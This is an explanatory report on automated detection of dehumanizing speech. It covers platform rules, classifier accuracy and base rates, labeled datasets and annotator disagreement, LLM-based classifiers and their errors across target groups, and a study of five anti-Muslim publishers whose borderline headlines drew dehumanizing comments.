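# Detecting dehumanizing speech with automated classifiers: single posts and the aggregate harm of an actor

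## Dehumanizing speech and how platforms check posts

Dehumanizing speech portrays a group of people as less than human, or denies them human qualities such as reason, feeling or individuality. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X forbid posts that call an ethnic group vermin, and their software has a fair chance of catching such a post because the whole violation is in one sentence. The harm is harder to detect when it is spread over many posts. For example, a news page might publish crime stories for a year and mention members of the same ethnic group only when police arrest one of them. Every story may be true, and every headline is about a particular person and a particular offense. A daily reader could still come away with much the same picture of the group as the vermin post gives outright, even though quite possibly no headline broke a rule.

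Large platforms mostly look for dehumanizing speech one post at a time. Software scores each post, and a high enough score leads to removal, reduced reach or review by a human moderator. This works fairly well on the vermin post but does almost nothing about the news page.

### What makes speech dehumanizing

Psychologists often start from Nick Haslam's distinction between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization, two ways of denying that people are fully human. *Animalistic dehumanisation as a social influence strategy* (Quiamzade and Lalot, 2023) explains that each rests on a different sense of the word "human". Animalistic dehumanization denies a group the qualities that separate people from other animals, such as self-control and complex emotion. Calling people vermin is a blunt example. Mechanistic dehumanization denies a group the warmth, emotion and individuality typical of people,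 which makes its members look like machines.

The year of crime headlines does not fit neatly into either form. It strips out individuality by portraying every member of the group as the same character, and if the stories dwell on savagery and impulse, it also drifts toward the animalistic form. This is implicit dehumanization, which portrays a group as less than human through the choice of stories and verbs, generalization or hints. Explicit dehumanization directly compares the group to something such as vermin or a disease.

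Changing a few words in a text may affect how readers see a group, even after they read a counter-message. In 2011 Quiamzade and Lalot stopped 81 men in the street in a Swiss city and gave each of them an invented reader's letter about Roma beggars having breakfast at a train station. In one version the beggars were "barking away" and their way of eating was "beast-like". A second version was unflattering but described them as human (they chatted, and ate in an "unsophisticated" way), and a third was favorable. Everyone then read a text defending the rights of Roma beggars. That text removed the bad impression left by the unflattering human version, but not the disgust produced by the animal wording. The men who had read the animal wording were also more inclined to discriminate afterwards, for instance in hiring. This is one small study, with about 25 to 30 men per version, and many locals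 already despised the group it asked about. The questionnaire took ten minutes, so we know only that the impression outlasted one counter-message.

In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) cite earlier psychological work on why vermin metaphors are so powerful. In this account, vermin threaten people but have no thoughts or desires of their own, so the audience sees a threat that can't be reasoned with. Propagandists used the metaphor against Jews in Nazi Germany and against Tutsis in Rwanda. Mendelsohn and her colleagues treat it as one of several components of dehumanization. The others they try to measure in text are very negative evaluation, moral disgust and denial of agency, which means denying that a group can feel, act or think.

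The element of threat connects dehumanization to a related idea, dangerous speech. In *Dangerous Speech and Dangerous Ideology*, Jonathan Leader Maynard and Susan Benesch (2016) define it as speech that raises the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group. This risk depends on the words, but also on the speaker, the audience, the social and historical setting, and the medium. Dehumanization is one way such speech makes violence look acceptable. Another is threat construction, in which the speaker presents the group as a danger to the audience, so that attacking it looks like self-defense.

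On this account, the crime headlines construct a threat, which they can do without insults. Whether they are also dangerous speech depends on facts outside the headlines, such as the size and mood of the audience and any recent violence. Plenty of dehumanizing speech isn't dangerous in this sense, because nobody who hears it is likely to act on it or approve when others do.

Dehumanizing speech is also different from insult. Calling a group stupid or cowardly is an insult, but it attributes human failings to the group. Hate speech is the wider category, which also includes slurs, threats and calls for exclusion. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) uses a public collection of about 41,000 labeled texts, of which 906 are labeled "dehumanization". The other hateful texts have labels such as derogation, animosity and threatening language. Dehumanization is hard to separate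 from other hate speech in practice. The best of the four language models tested was right 78% of the time at telling the two apart, compared with 85% when the comparison texts were a mixture of hateful and harmless ones.

Criticism of a religion or a state targets a doctrine or an institution. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", and X (formerly Twitter) also permits criticism of institutions, practices and ideas. The distinction is not always clear, because a writer can name a religion and mean its followers. Meta partly accounts for this, and may also remove an attack on a belief if the attack is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against the people who hold it.

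### What happens to a post

A post-level classifier is a model that scores a single post for rule violations without considering the author's other posts. X trains its abuse model on past violations it detected, according to its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025). It also runs simpler pattern and keyword checks alongside the model, mainly to react quickly to new forms of abuse.

The platform then picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags a post. In its *Singapore Online Safety Report 2025* (2025), a filing to Singapore's regulator, X says its system acts on its own above "a sufficient threshold", generally in egregious cases such as child sexual exploitation, but gives no figure. Other suspicious posts go to human reviewers.

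Instead of removing a post, X can reduce its audience, for example by taking it out of search results and home timelines or by ranking it lower among replies. X also does not amplify posts that it considers "marginally abusive", or posts that its software has flagged but no human has checked yet. Platforms can therefore limit borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking a rule without clearly doing so, but they apply these limits to each post separately.

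Google's *How YouTube evolves and enforces its policies* says that human reviewers check what the software flags, and that YouTube uses their decisions to train its models further. This helps the models keep up with new wording. But a pattern that reviewers never see as a single item, such as a year of headlines, never becomes a training example.

The last step is the appeal. Meta (2024) wrote that it notifies the author, explains the rule, and offers a second review, after which the decision is final. A person who reported a post can also ask for another review. When X requires an author to remove a post, the author can delete it or appeal, and X hides the post behind a notice in the meantime.

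Four terms describe how well such a system does. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-violating posts that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging usually improves precision and lowers recall. The base rate is the share of all checked posts that break the rule, and people tend to underrate its importance.

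Saffari and colleagues' best result on the mixed test, from a Claude model of February 2025, works out to a recall of about 93%, a false-positive rate of about 24% and a precision of about 80%. But exactly half of the texts in that test were dehumanizing. If the true share were one post in a thousand, the same model run on a million posts would catch about 930 of the 1,000 dehumanizing posts and wrongly flag about 240,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. This somewhat overstates the problem, because nearly half of the comparison texts were themselves hateful, and ordinary posts would be easier to classify correctly. But even with a false-positive rate of 1%, only about 9% of the flags would be correct, and at 0.1%, a little under half would be.

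Platforms know this, which is partly why they still use human reviewers. According to a transparency report X published for the European Union, reviewers check each item in a test sample to confirm an automated rule's precision before the company launches it. Afterwards X watches for jumps in complaints and overturned decisions, and it uses appeals and successful appeals as its indicator of error. Those figures give some indication of false positives but very little of recall, since authors don't appeal when the system takes no action on their posts.

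### What the rules forbid

As of October 2026, Meta's rule puts dehumanizing speech in the more severe of two tiers. It forbids "comparisons to or generalizations about animals, pathogens, or other sub-human life forms" when they target people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, or for their immigration status. Its examples include insects, microbes, "savages" and "monsters".

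As of July 2026, YouTube's broader *Hate speech policy* prohibits calling a group subhuman or "comparing them to animals, insects, pests, disease, or any other non-human entity".

X spreads its rules on hateful and dehumanizing speech over several pages. The one sentence on hateful conduct in its published rules summary bans attacks on people for race, religious affiliation and other listed characteristics, but doesn't mention dehumanization. The full hateful-conduct policy prohibits dehumanizing a group of people on the basis of religion, race, ethnicity and other listed characteristics. A separate policy, *Abusive profile information*, bars abusive content that "reduces someone to less than human" from usernames, display names and bios. The penalty is permanent suspension at the first violation.

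Until January 7, 2025, Meta's ban on dehumanizing comparisons also covered feces, filth, diseases such as cancer, and certain objects. That day the company rewrote its policy and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks platforms' terms. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) listed some of what users could now do, including comparing women to household objects, calling ethnic groups "filth" and calling a transgender person "it". Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, presented the changes as a fix for systems that had become too complicated to enforce, and the company's stated aim was to allow more speech. The complaint about enforcement has some merit, given the arithmetic of false positives.

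Meta's present text is stricter on filth than the Axios list suggests, because it still bans insults about "dirtiness". Those insults are now in the lower tier, though, which protects people for characteristics such as ethnicity and religion but not for immigration status. That fits the leaked guidance that The Intercept (2025) published, which includes a sentence calling immigrants filthy among its examples of permitted speech. The rules on crime changed in a similar way. The old upper tier forbade saying that all members of a group are criminals or thieves. The present one covers only violent criminals and sexual predators, and allegations of "basic criminality" have moved down among the insults. Judging by the two texts, writing that immigrants are thieves broke Meta's rules in 2024 but does not now.

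### One post or a year of them

Meta, X and YouTube write their rules for a single piece of content. Meta's prohibition applies to "content targeting a person or group", and it exempts groups described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes, or as making up less than half of a larger group. The exemption is sensible for one post, because a headline about two men convicted of assault is only about those two men, and a newspaper has to be able to print it. But each of three hundred such headlines would also qualify, and the rule has no provision for judging them together. X acts "at the post level when a specific post violates the X Rules". YouTube considers the purpose of the content someone uploads, though in "rare cases" it may penalize repeated abuse of a group across several uploads.

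There are decent reasons to write rules about single posts. Authors know what to avoid, and reviewers have something definite to check. If an author appeals, both sides know what they are arguing about. To write a rule against a year of headlines, a platform would have to decide how many crime stories are too many, and whether a local paper that simply covers the courts is doing the same thing as a page set up to frighten people.

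EU regulators already consider both individual posts and large-scale effects. The European Commission monitors how quickly platforms review individual notices under its hate-speech code. The board of national regulators under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, holds that systemic risks concern large-scale effects "rather than individual pieces of content", according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

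A body of text can be measured as a whole for some purposes. Mendelsohn and colleagues studied *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015 and found that the word "homosexual" had become much more strongly associated with dehumanizing attitudes than "gay". A reader could hardly have established this from any one article. But the researchers were tracing how the newspaper's language changed, and did not need to decide whether the *Times* was doing harm or what anyone should do about it. A platform would have to decide both about an actor, meaning whoever is responsible for a body of material, whether a person, page, channel, website or network of accounts.

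In 2021, Abdalla, Ally and Jabri-Markwell studied five anti-Muslim publishers and suggested that samples of an actor's borderline content could predict its aggregate harm, meaning the total harm done by all of its material, including posts that look harmless individually. If they are right, a platform could assess an actor without finding a violation in any particular headline. To do so, it would need a defensible way to judge borderline posts together and a model that can do this without also flagging ordinary local newspapers. It is unclear whether either exists, and whether such a model is possible depends heavily on how well classifiers perform on single posts.

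## Building and testing a classifier for single posts

Teams that build a post-level classifier for dehumanizing speech follow much the same steps. They decide what counts as dehumanizing, collect texts, pay people to label them, train or prompt a model, and test the result, ideally separately for each target group. Many of the problems in published classifiers come from the definition and the labels, although the choice of model gets most of the attention.

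### Turning a definition into something countable

Software can't detect "denial of humanness" directly, so it has to look for signs of it in text. Mendelsohn and colleagues made the first large computational attempt to find such signs. They used word lists and word vectors to measure four components of dehumanization: very negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and the vermin metaphor.

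One list contains 20,000 English words that human raters scored from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant). Averaging the scores of the words in a paragraph that mentions a group gives a crude measure of negative evaluation. It is crude because a sentence like "A violently attacked B" scores as unpleasant even if the writer is on B's side. A second list, of 900 verbs, partly fixes this by scoring the writer's likely attitude to each party. For "attack", the scores are −0.6 toward the attacker and 0.23 toward the victim. A third list marks whether the subject of a verb is in control, so someone who searches has high agency and someone who waits has low agency. The share of high-agency verbs among the verbs attached to a group's name measures how much agency the writer attributes to the group.

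Word vectors capture looser associations. The program word2vec processes the whole collection and assigns each word a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For the vermin metaphor, the researchers averaged the vectors of "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches" and a few similar words, and measured how close the vector for "gay" or "homosexual" was to that average. For moral disgust, they did the same with about thirty words and word stems such as "sin" and "pervert". They also averaged the pleasantness and power ratings of the 500 words nearest to each group name, as further measures of evaluation and agency.

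The vectors can pick up a comparison that nobody makes outright. No *New York Times* writer in the collection called gay people vermin, and the three paragraphs that mention the idea criticize it. But in the vectors, built from all of the newspaper's articles in the collection (1986 to 2015), "homosexual" was closer to the vermin words than "gay" was. Over the thirty years, "gay" moved away from both vermin and disgust, while "homosexual" stayed the same distance from vermin and moved closer to disgust after 2000. By 2015 the nearest words to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", and the nearest to "homosexual" included "adultery" and "pedophilia".

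The newspaper's own rules on usage may explain some of this. Many newspapers began restricting the word "homosexual" in 2006, and since 2013 the *Times* has kept it for sexual activity, clinical contexts and other people's words. In 2014 it appeared in 208 paragraphs, against 3,669 for "gay". If reporters stop using the word for ordinary people, a larger share of the remaining uses will come from quoted opponents of gay rights, and the word will look worse even if no journalist's attitude has changed.

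Mendelsohn and her colleagues found a version of this problem when they checked the measures against human judgment. For each of the four vector-based measures, they took 120 paragraphs from the two extremes and paid three crowdworkers to rate each one. The ratings agreed with the measures of negative evaluation, disgust and vermin, but ratings of agency did not differ significantly between the two extremes. The gap between the extremes was widest when workers judged the views of people mentioned in the paragraph, and narrowest when they judged the author's. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may reflect events and other people's attitudes more than the journalists' own. In 1999, for instance, the words closest to "gay" in the vector space were more unpleasant than in almost any other year, largely because the newspaper was covering the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student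 in Wyoming.

The same confusion would affect the year of crime headlines. A newspaper that reports attacks on a minority and a page that reports every crime by members of that minority would both put the group's name next to violent words. The verb list helps distinguish the two because it separates attackers from victims. It doesn't help distinguish the page from a local paper that covers the courts, since both use the same verbs with the same subjects.

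In *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse*, Baes, Raszewski and colleagues (2026) applied the same general design to 10.3 million posts from incel forums, where men who feel shut out of sex and relationships mostly blame women for it. They added a fifth component, mind denial (treating people as if they had no thoughts or feelings), replaced the vermin words with a broad list of animals, and used a newer kind of language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it.

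Terms for women were slightly more dehumanized overall than terms for men, but none of the five components showed a reliable difference by itself, and little changed between 2018 and 2024. Baes and colleagues cite an earlier study of metaphors on one incel forum that makes this less surprising. About 52% of the dehumanizing metaphors there were aimed at women, 27% at incels themselves and 21% at other men. The forums are hostile to nearly everyone, so comparing two targets within them shows little difference, and we can infer little from that about how bad the language is in absolute terms.

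Measures of this kind describe how a large body of text treats a group, and they are close to useless for judging one post. Saffari and colleagues adapted all four of the 2020 components to single texts, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 55% on test sets where guessing would get 50%. A rule that required all four signs at once caught almost nothing. A signal that is very weak in one post can still become clear over thousands, which is mildly encouraging for judging an actor by a year of posts. But only random error averages out. A measure that counts reported events as the writer's attitude makes the same error in every post, so adding more posts doesn't help.

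### Finding enough examples

Training or testing a post-level classifier requires labeled examples, but a random sample of posts contains very few dehumanizing ones. Teams therefore search for likely candidates to label, and the search method affects what the classifier can learn.

The simplest method is to search for keywords. In *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) collected 565,304 paragraphs from film subtitles and political forums by searching for names of groups, words for animals and words of disgust. They left these paragraphs unlabeled and labeled a separate 918 samples by hand. Even after the keyword search, only 55 of the 918 were dehumanizing according to both annotators, and about 42% of those 55 were animal metaphors.

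Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Explicit*, tried to collect a wider range of dehumanizing posts in English and German. They started with ten years of Twitter and Reddit posts that mentioned a potential target group, then searched for posts similar in meaning to three kinds of example sentence: templates based on psychologists' questionnaires, such as a statement that a given group is childish in its decisions; dehumanizing posts from existing datasets; and sentences generated by a language model. The search produced almost 500,000 candidates, of which they had 16,000 labeled.

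The three kinds of sentence differed in how well they found each type of dehumanization. When the researchers looked for explicit animal comparisons, 54% of the candidates found with the questionnaire templates were dehumanizing, compared with 21% for the sentences the model invented and 16% for those from older datasets. For implicit mechanistic dehumanization, which portrays people as cold, passive or interchangeable, the invented sentences did best, at 65%. The older datasets were no use for finding implicit cases because they contain almost only explicit ones. A classifier built on them alone will probably detect mostly explicit dehumanization, such as comparisons to vermin.

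Searching this way also makes dehumanizing posts more common in the dataset than on a real platform. In the English half of the new dataset, annotators marked about 40% of the candidates for explicit dehumanization and 59% of those for implicit dehumanization. Such a test can still be used to compare two models, but the measured precision will be far higher than on a real platform, as with Saffari and colleagues' half-and-half tests.

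### Where annotators disagree

The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Agreement on dehumanization is low by most standards. Engelmann and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.48 to 0.49, or about 0.55 without the cases where either was unsure. In the English part of the bilingual dataset, alpha was 0.58 for comparisons with animals, 0.28 for portraying people as subhuman, and 0.29 for each of the two implicit types. A common rule of thumb sets the minimum at 0.6 on a similar scale, although Assenmacher and colleagues cite an argument that this is too strict for subjective judgments.

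Annotators disagree partly because some posts lack context. One post in the bilingual dataset says "they're actually maggots over there", which could describe people or a rubbish bin. Engelmann and colleagues had a text that mocked "Newslime", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that Gavin Newsom was governor of California. More careful annotators would not resolve these cases, because the information isn't in the post.

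Assenmacher and colleagues told annotators to mark a post as implicitly dehumanizing if it portrayed a group as rude, irrational, unintelligent, immature or immoral. This follows from Haslam's idea that the opposite traits separate people from animals. Under those instructions, a post comparing Republican politicians to toddlers is dehumanizing. Most people would call it an insult, and it attributes failings that only humans have. The broad definition is quite likely one reason so many of the English candidates for implicit dehumanization counted as positive. A platform that adopted the definition would have to act on a large share of ordinary political abuse.

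The definition is also narrow. A post that calls a group childish is implicit only in that it doesn't mention an animal, and it still makes a claim about the group in words an annotator can underline. A true headline about one man's arrest makes no such claim, so an annotator following these instructions would rightly leave it unmarked. A model can therefore score well on the implicit part of this dataset without learning to recognize a news page that publishes three hundred such headlines.

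Teams handle disagreement between annotators in different ways. Assenmacher and colleagues took a majority vote for most of their labels. For the test data, three of the researchers labeled the posts themselves, agreed with one another about as often as the crowdworkers had, and then discussed their differences until they settled on a common answer. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, kept the disagreement in their labels. They collected 1,600 tweets about immigration and had an average of eight people judge whether each one used a given metaphor, such as immigrants as water, vermin or an invading army. Two researchers had reached an alpha of 0.67 in a pilot, but the crowd reached only 0.32. So they used the share of people who saw the metaphor as the correct label, and a tweet could be labeled 30% metaphorical.

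### Training a model or prompting one

A team with labeled examples can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on those examples. Or it can leave the model unchanged and describe the task in a prompt, with or without a few examples.

Engelmann and colleagues' 2024 experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows the central trade-off clearly. They fine-tuned HateBERT, a small language model specialized in abusive text, and compared it with a baseline that relied on keywords and the average pleasantness of a paragraph. They also tried three versions of HateBERT that earlier researchers had trained on other kinds of abuse. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The last column follows from the other figures.

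| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong flags for every 100 dehumanizing texts in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and word pleasantness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.36 | about 238 |
| HateBERT trained on offensive language | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.48 | about 143 |
| HateBERT trained on abuse | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | about 57 |
| HateBERT trained on hate speech | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.27 | about 13 |
| HateBERT fine-tuned on dehumanization | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 | about 29 |

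If a moderator's pile contains 100 dehumanizing texts among many others, the keyword baseline finds 75 of them and wrongly flags about 238 other texts, so the moderator reads roughly four flagged texts for each correct one. Fine-tuned HateBERT finds 55 and wrongly flags about 29. The keyword baseline therefore catches 20 more dehumanizing texts, but each brings about ten extra false alarms. That may be acceptable if a human reads every flag and a missed post could do serious harm. Neither method is accurate enough for automatic removal, since three out of four removals would be mistakes with the keyword baseline and one in three with HateBERT.

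On the full unlabeled collection, the keyword method flagged 10.6% of the paragraphs and fine-tuned HateBERT flagged 8.0%. Multiplying each share by the classifier's precision and dividing by its recall gives an estimate of how much of the collection is dehumanizing, which is about 3% for the keyword method and about 10% for HateBERT. These estimates can't both be right, so for at least one of the classifiers, the precision and recall measured on the small labeled sample do not hold in the larger collection it came from.

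Assenmacher and colleagues compared 14 methods on their bilingual data. Among the fine-tuned models, larger ones did slightly better. Averaged over the four types of dehumanization in English, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had the highest F1 of any method, at 0.77. The version with 8 billion parameters, which is much cheaper to run, reached 0.76, and HateBERT reached 0.74. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted with examples but not fine-tuned, reached 0.73. Adding examples to a prompt improved results by an average of 12% over a description of the task alone.

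Fine-tuning beat a strong model with good examples in its prompt by only about 0.04, so a team that can't afford to label thousands of posts can get most of the performance by prompting. Models fine-tuned on English were also about as good at finding explicit dehumanization in German as models fine-tuned on German. They were better at finding comparisons with machines and objects, because the German data contained few such posts.

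One weakness of prompting is that small choices in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Saffari and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the harder of their two tests, the models had to separate dehumanization from other hate speech. Claude got 54% right when the prompt only asked whether a group was dehumanized, and 78% when the prompt included five examples and asked for a grade of "none", "subtle" or "blatant".

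A further result suggests that the examples did not teach Claude the concept. The 78% comes from counting only "blatant" as a yes. When the researchers also counted "subtle", accuracy was 54%, the same as with no examples. Claude was marking many hateful posts as subtly dehumanizing, and the improvement came from ignoring those answers. Whether they were wrong depends on the labels. The dataset's definition of dehumanization mostly concerns words like "leeches" and "cockroaches", and some of the answers might have counted as correct under Assenmacher and colleagues' broader instructions. Swapping the five examples for a different five also lowered Claude's accuracy by 7 points.

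The other models were far behind on this test. Qwen reached 68% and Mistral 58%, and GPT-4.1-mini never did better than chance. A classifier that flags every text in a set that is half dehumanizing has perfect recall and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Several of the reported F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.68 are therefore no better than the score from flagging everything.

Mendelsohn and Budak combined prompting with the older vector approach. They asked a language model to pick out the metaphorical words in a tweet and assign each to one of seven concepts, then divided the count by the natural logarithm of the number of words in the tweet plus one. A six-word tweet with one water metaphor therefore scores 1/ln 7, or 0.51. To this score they added the similarity between the whole tweet and a set of short example sentences such as "they flood in", which catches some tweets that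 evoke a concept without an obviously metaphorical word. The method needs no labeled training data.

They measured the chance that it scores a randomly chosen metaphorical tweet higher than a randomly chosen plain one, where 0.5 is guessing. With GPT-4-Turbo as the language model, the result was 0.75 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of annotators thought so, and 0.84 when the threshold was 70%. The model did better on the tweets that people found clearer, which suggests that some of what looks like model error is disagreement among the annotators.

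Mendelsohn and Budak then scored 400,000 US tweets from 2018 and 2019. Conservatives used dehumanizing metaphors for immigrants more than liberals did, though the gap varied a lot between concepts. More extreme liberals used more metaphors of animals, vermin and parasites than moderate liberals did. Tweets with these metaphors also got more retweets, mostly when the author was liberal. Some of this language is probably not hostile. The researchers' examples of animal metaphor include "sheltering and feeding refugees", which a charity might write in an appeal. A metaphor score can help describe how a debate is worded, but a platform that used it to find violations would also flag such appeals.

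These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so the published scores probably understate what a team could achieve today. The problem with the labels would remain, though. If two careful people agree only modestly better than chance on whether a post is implicitly dehumanizing, then beyond a certain point a higher score mainly means that the model has learned how one research team tends to judge posts.

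### Errors that fall on particular groups

A classifier's average score can hide large differences between the groups it is meant to protect. When Saffari and colleagues broke their results down by target group, Claude's F1 was fairly even across the ten most common groups, though slightly lower for posts about women and trans people. The other three models did much worse on posts about women, Muslims and trans people than on posts about the other groups.

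They then looked at wrong flags and misses by Claude and Mistral, the two models they considered strongest. Mistral was especially prone to flagging posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanizing when the posts were labeled only as hateful. Claude also did this for some of these groups, but less often. Mistral tended to miss dehumanization of refugees and South Asians, and Claude missed more when the targets were lesbians or immigrants. Wrong flags were more common than misses for most groups.

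Some of the reasons are visible in the individual mistakes. Both models too often flagged aggressive language as dehumanizing. Claude flagged 283 of the 652 posts labeled as derogation (open insults or demeaning remarks) and 17 of the 36 labeled as threats. Mistral flagged 80% of the derogation and all but three of the threats. Claude also flagged a complaint about benefits for "illegals", apparently because of that word. The models often missed animal comparisons that a post only implied. Assenmacher and colleagues found that their models for explicit mechanistic dehumanization tended to miss posts that treated women as sexual objects. Their models for implicit dehumanization also wrongly flagged some posts that quoted a stereotype in order to reject it.

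These comparisons between groups are less reliable than they look. Saffari and colleagues divided the number of wrong flags for a group by all the test posts about that group, including the dehumanizing ones, which can't be wrongly flagged. Suppose a model wrongly flags half of all non-dehumanizing posts, whoever they are about. If 80 of 100 posts about one group are non-dehumanizing and only 20 of 100 about another, the model makes 40 wrong flags for the first group and 10 for the second, so it looks four times as biased against the first. The significance tests don't resolve this, because they test whether each group's error rate is above zero, not whether the rates differ. The samples are also small, with 68 posts about refugees and 45 about South Asians in the harder test.

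If a classifier's true recall for one group is near 70%, a team needs around 80 dehumanizing posts about that group to measure it to within about 10 percentage points. Ten groups would require about 800 posts, nearly as many as the 906 in the whole collection that Saffari and colleagues used, and those 906 are spread very unevenly across groups.

How much each type of error matters depends on the platform's rules. Most of the wrong flags in the harder test were hateful posts in the wrong category, which many platforms would remove anyway. The misses matter more for some groups than for others. Meta's rule on insults, for instance, leaves out immigration status. If a classifier mistakes a dehumanizing post for an insult, the post still breaks a rule if it targets someone for being Muslim, but is permitted if it targets someone for being an immigrant. Claude's weakness on posts about immigrants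 is therefore worse than an equal weakness on most other groups would be, at least on Facebook and Instagram.

### Losing the common yardstick

For years, researchers have compared their classifiers with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

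Perspective was never a good detector of dehumanization. When Assenmacher and colleagues tried it on their data, it did reasonably well on posts that compared a group to a virus in plainly hostile words, but it tended to miss posts such as a joke that the writer's dogs must be Republicans, because when one barks they all bark. *Decoding Hate*, an essay by the head of the Decoding Antisemitism project, which has labeled more than 300,000 online comments, reports that roughly three-quarters of antisemitic comments in published studies scored below Perspective's toxicity thresholds. It also reports that Perspective gave inflated scores to comments that named an identity group, whatever they said about it.

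Perspective was useful as a shared reference point, although its scores could shift when Jigsaw retrained the model without notice. If two teams published results on different data, and each also reported how Perspective did on its own data, a reader could get some idea of whose data was harder. From January nobody will be able to run that comparison on new data, or check an old one, unless someone saved the scores. Teams that switch to prompting a commercial chatbot will face the same risk, since its owner can also change or retire the model.

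A platform or research group can keep its own test set, with enough posts for each target group, and run every new model on it alongside an old model that it stores itself. The fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters would work, since its weights are public and no provider can withdraw a stored copy. The test set will need regular additions because hostile phrases change quickly. Decoding Antisemitism describes commenters who repeatedly write that a certain influencer "is not suicidal". The comment contains no slur and doesn't mention Jews, but to readers who follow the conspiracy theory, it means that a hidden Jewish power will murder him and make it look like suicide.

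## What post-by-post checks missed in five anti-Muslim publishers

A regular reader can find a meaning in a headline that a stranger would miss, as with the comment about the influencer who "is not suicidal". Someone who believes that Muslims are secretly taking over Europe will read a story about a new mosque as a sign that the plan is progressing. In *Dehumanisation of 'Outgroups' on Facebook and Twitter*, Abdalla, Ally and Jabri-Markwell (2021) studied five publishers that supplied such readers with stories.

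The researchers asked whether Facebook and Twitter (now X) detected explicit dehumanizing language about Muslims, whether a publisher needed such language to dehumanize Muslims, and what dehumanizing material looked like without it. They started with the comments under links to one website, found a lot of explicit dehumanization, and went back to the headlines to see what had prompted it. They did not measure how often similar headlines led to calm threads.

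### Five publishers and 244 headlines

The main publisher was Jihad Watch, which put out six or seven articles a day. It is a project of the David Horowitz Freedom Center in the United States and a central site of the "counter-jihad" movement, which claims that Islam is at war with the West and that Muslim immigration is a form of invasion. Researchers had classed the Center as a hate organization, but Facebook and Twitter had not. BareNakedIslam and Creeping Sharia also appeared to be American, and the Richardson Post was Australian. The fifth publisher was a network of self-described news sites with no named editors, almost no named authors and apparently a single creator.

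The researchers found two of the five publishers through the audiences of the others. They traced 193 public Facebook pages and groups that had shared Jihad Watch links, and judged that 31 of them existed mainly to portray Muslims as subhuman or as a threat to Western civilization. They found the anonymous network's articles circulating there. They noticed the Richardson Post through a page that Facebook recommended to one of the researchers while they were reading comments. Because the five publishers share some of their readers, they provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

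The headlines date from March to October 2020. Most samples include every headline about Muslims or Islam that a site published over five days to a month. The researchers analyzed the headlines but only a small selection of the articles, and they did not check whether the stories were true.

| Publisher | Headlines | Typical wording about Muslims | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jihad Watch | 126 | violent verbs, few explicit terms | long threads |
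| BareNakedIslam | 28 | "invaders" in a third of headlines | very few |
| Creeping Sharia | 60 | legal verbs such as "charged" | few |
| Anonymous network | 21 | violent verbs, no explicit terms | long threads |
| Richardson Post | 9 | violent verbs, some talk of conquest | long threads |

For the comments, the researchers used CrowdTangle, which tracked how posts performed, to find the five Facebook posts and five tweets with the most interactions in a sample. They sorted the comments into three categories, which they refined as they read: dehumanizing speech (including theories of a Muslim demographic invasion), wishes to expel Muslims, and wishes to see them dead. The paper gives neither the number of comments in each category nor any measure of agreement between coders. Even careful annotators agree little about implicit dehumanization, so we can trust the sorting more for plain insults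 and threats than for the "conceptions" that the first category also covers. Jabri-Markwell also works for the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, which campaigns for stricter platform rules, and the paper does not describe any coding done without knowledge of the publisher.

### The comments that stayed up

The researchers reported every comment that wished for Muslims to be killed or praised their genocide, and many that were dehumanizing but did neither. The platforms removed "only a very marginal few", but the researchers don't give a figure. The Australian Muslim Advocacy Network's *Submission to the Australian Government Exposure Draft of the Online Safety Bill* (2021) gives one for whole pages. In August 2020 the network reported 30 public Facebook pages that routinely shared material from three of the publishers, and Facebook removed one.

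This is good evidence about what happened after a report, but weak evidence about automatic detection, because the researchers could read only the comments that were still up. If Facebook's software had already deleted nine out of ten explicit comments, the remaining threads might have looked much the same. So we can't tell from the study what share of explicit comments the software caught, only that many got past it and that reporting them rarely helped.

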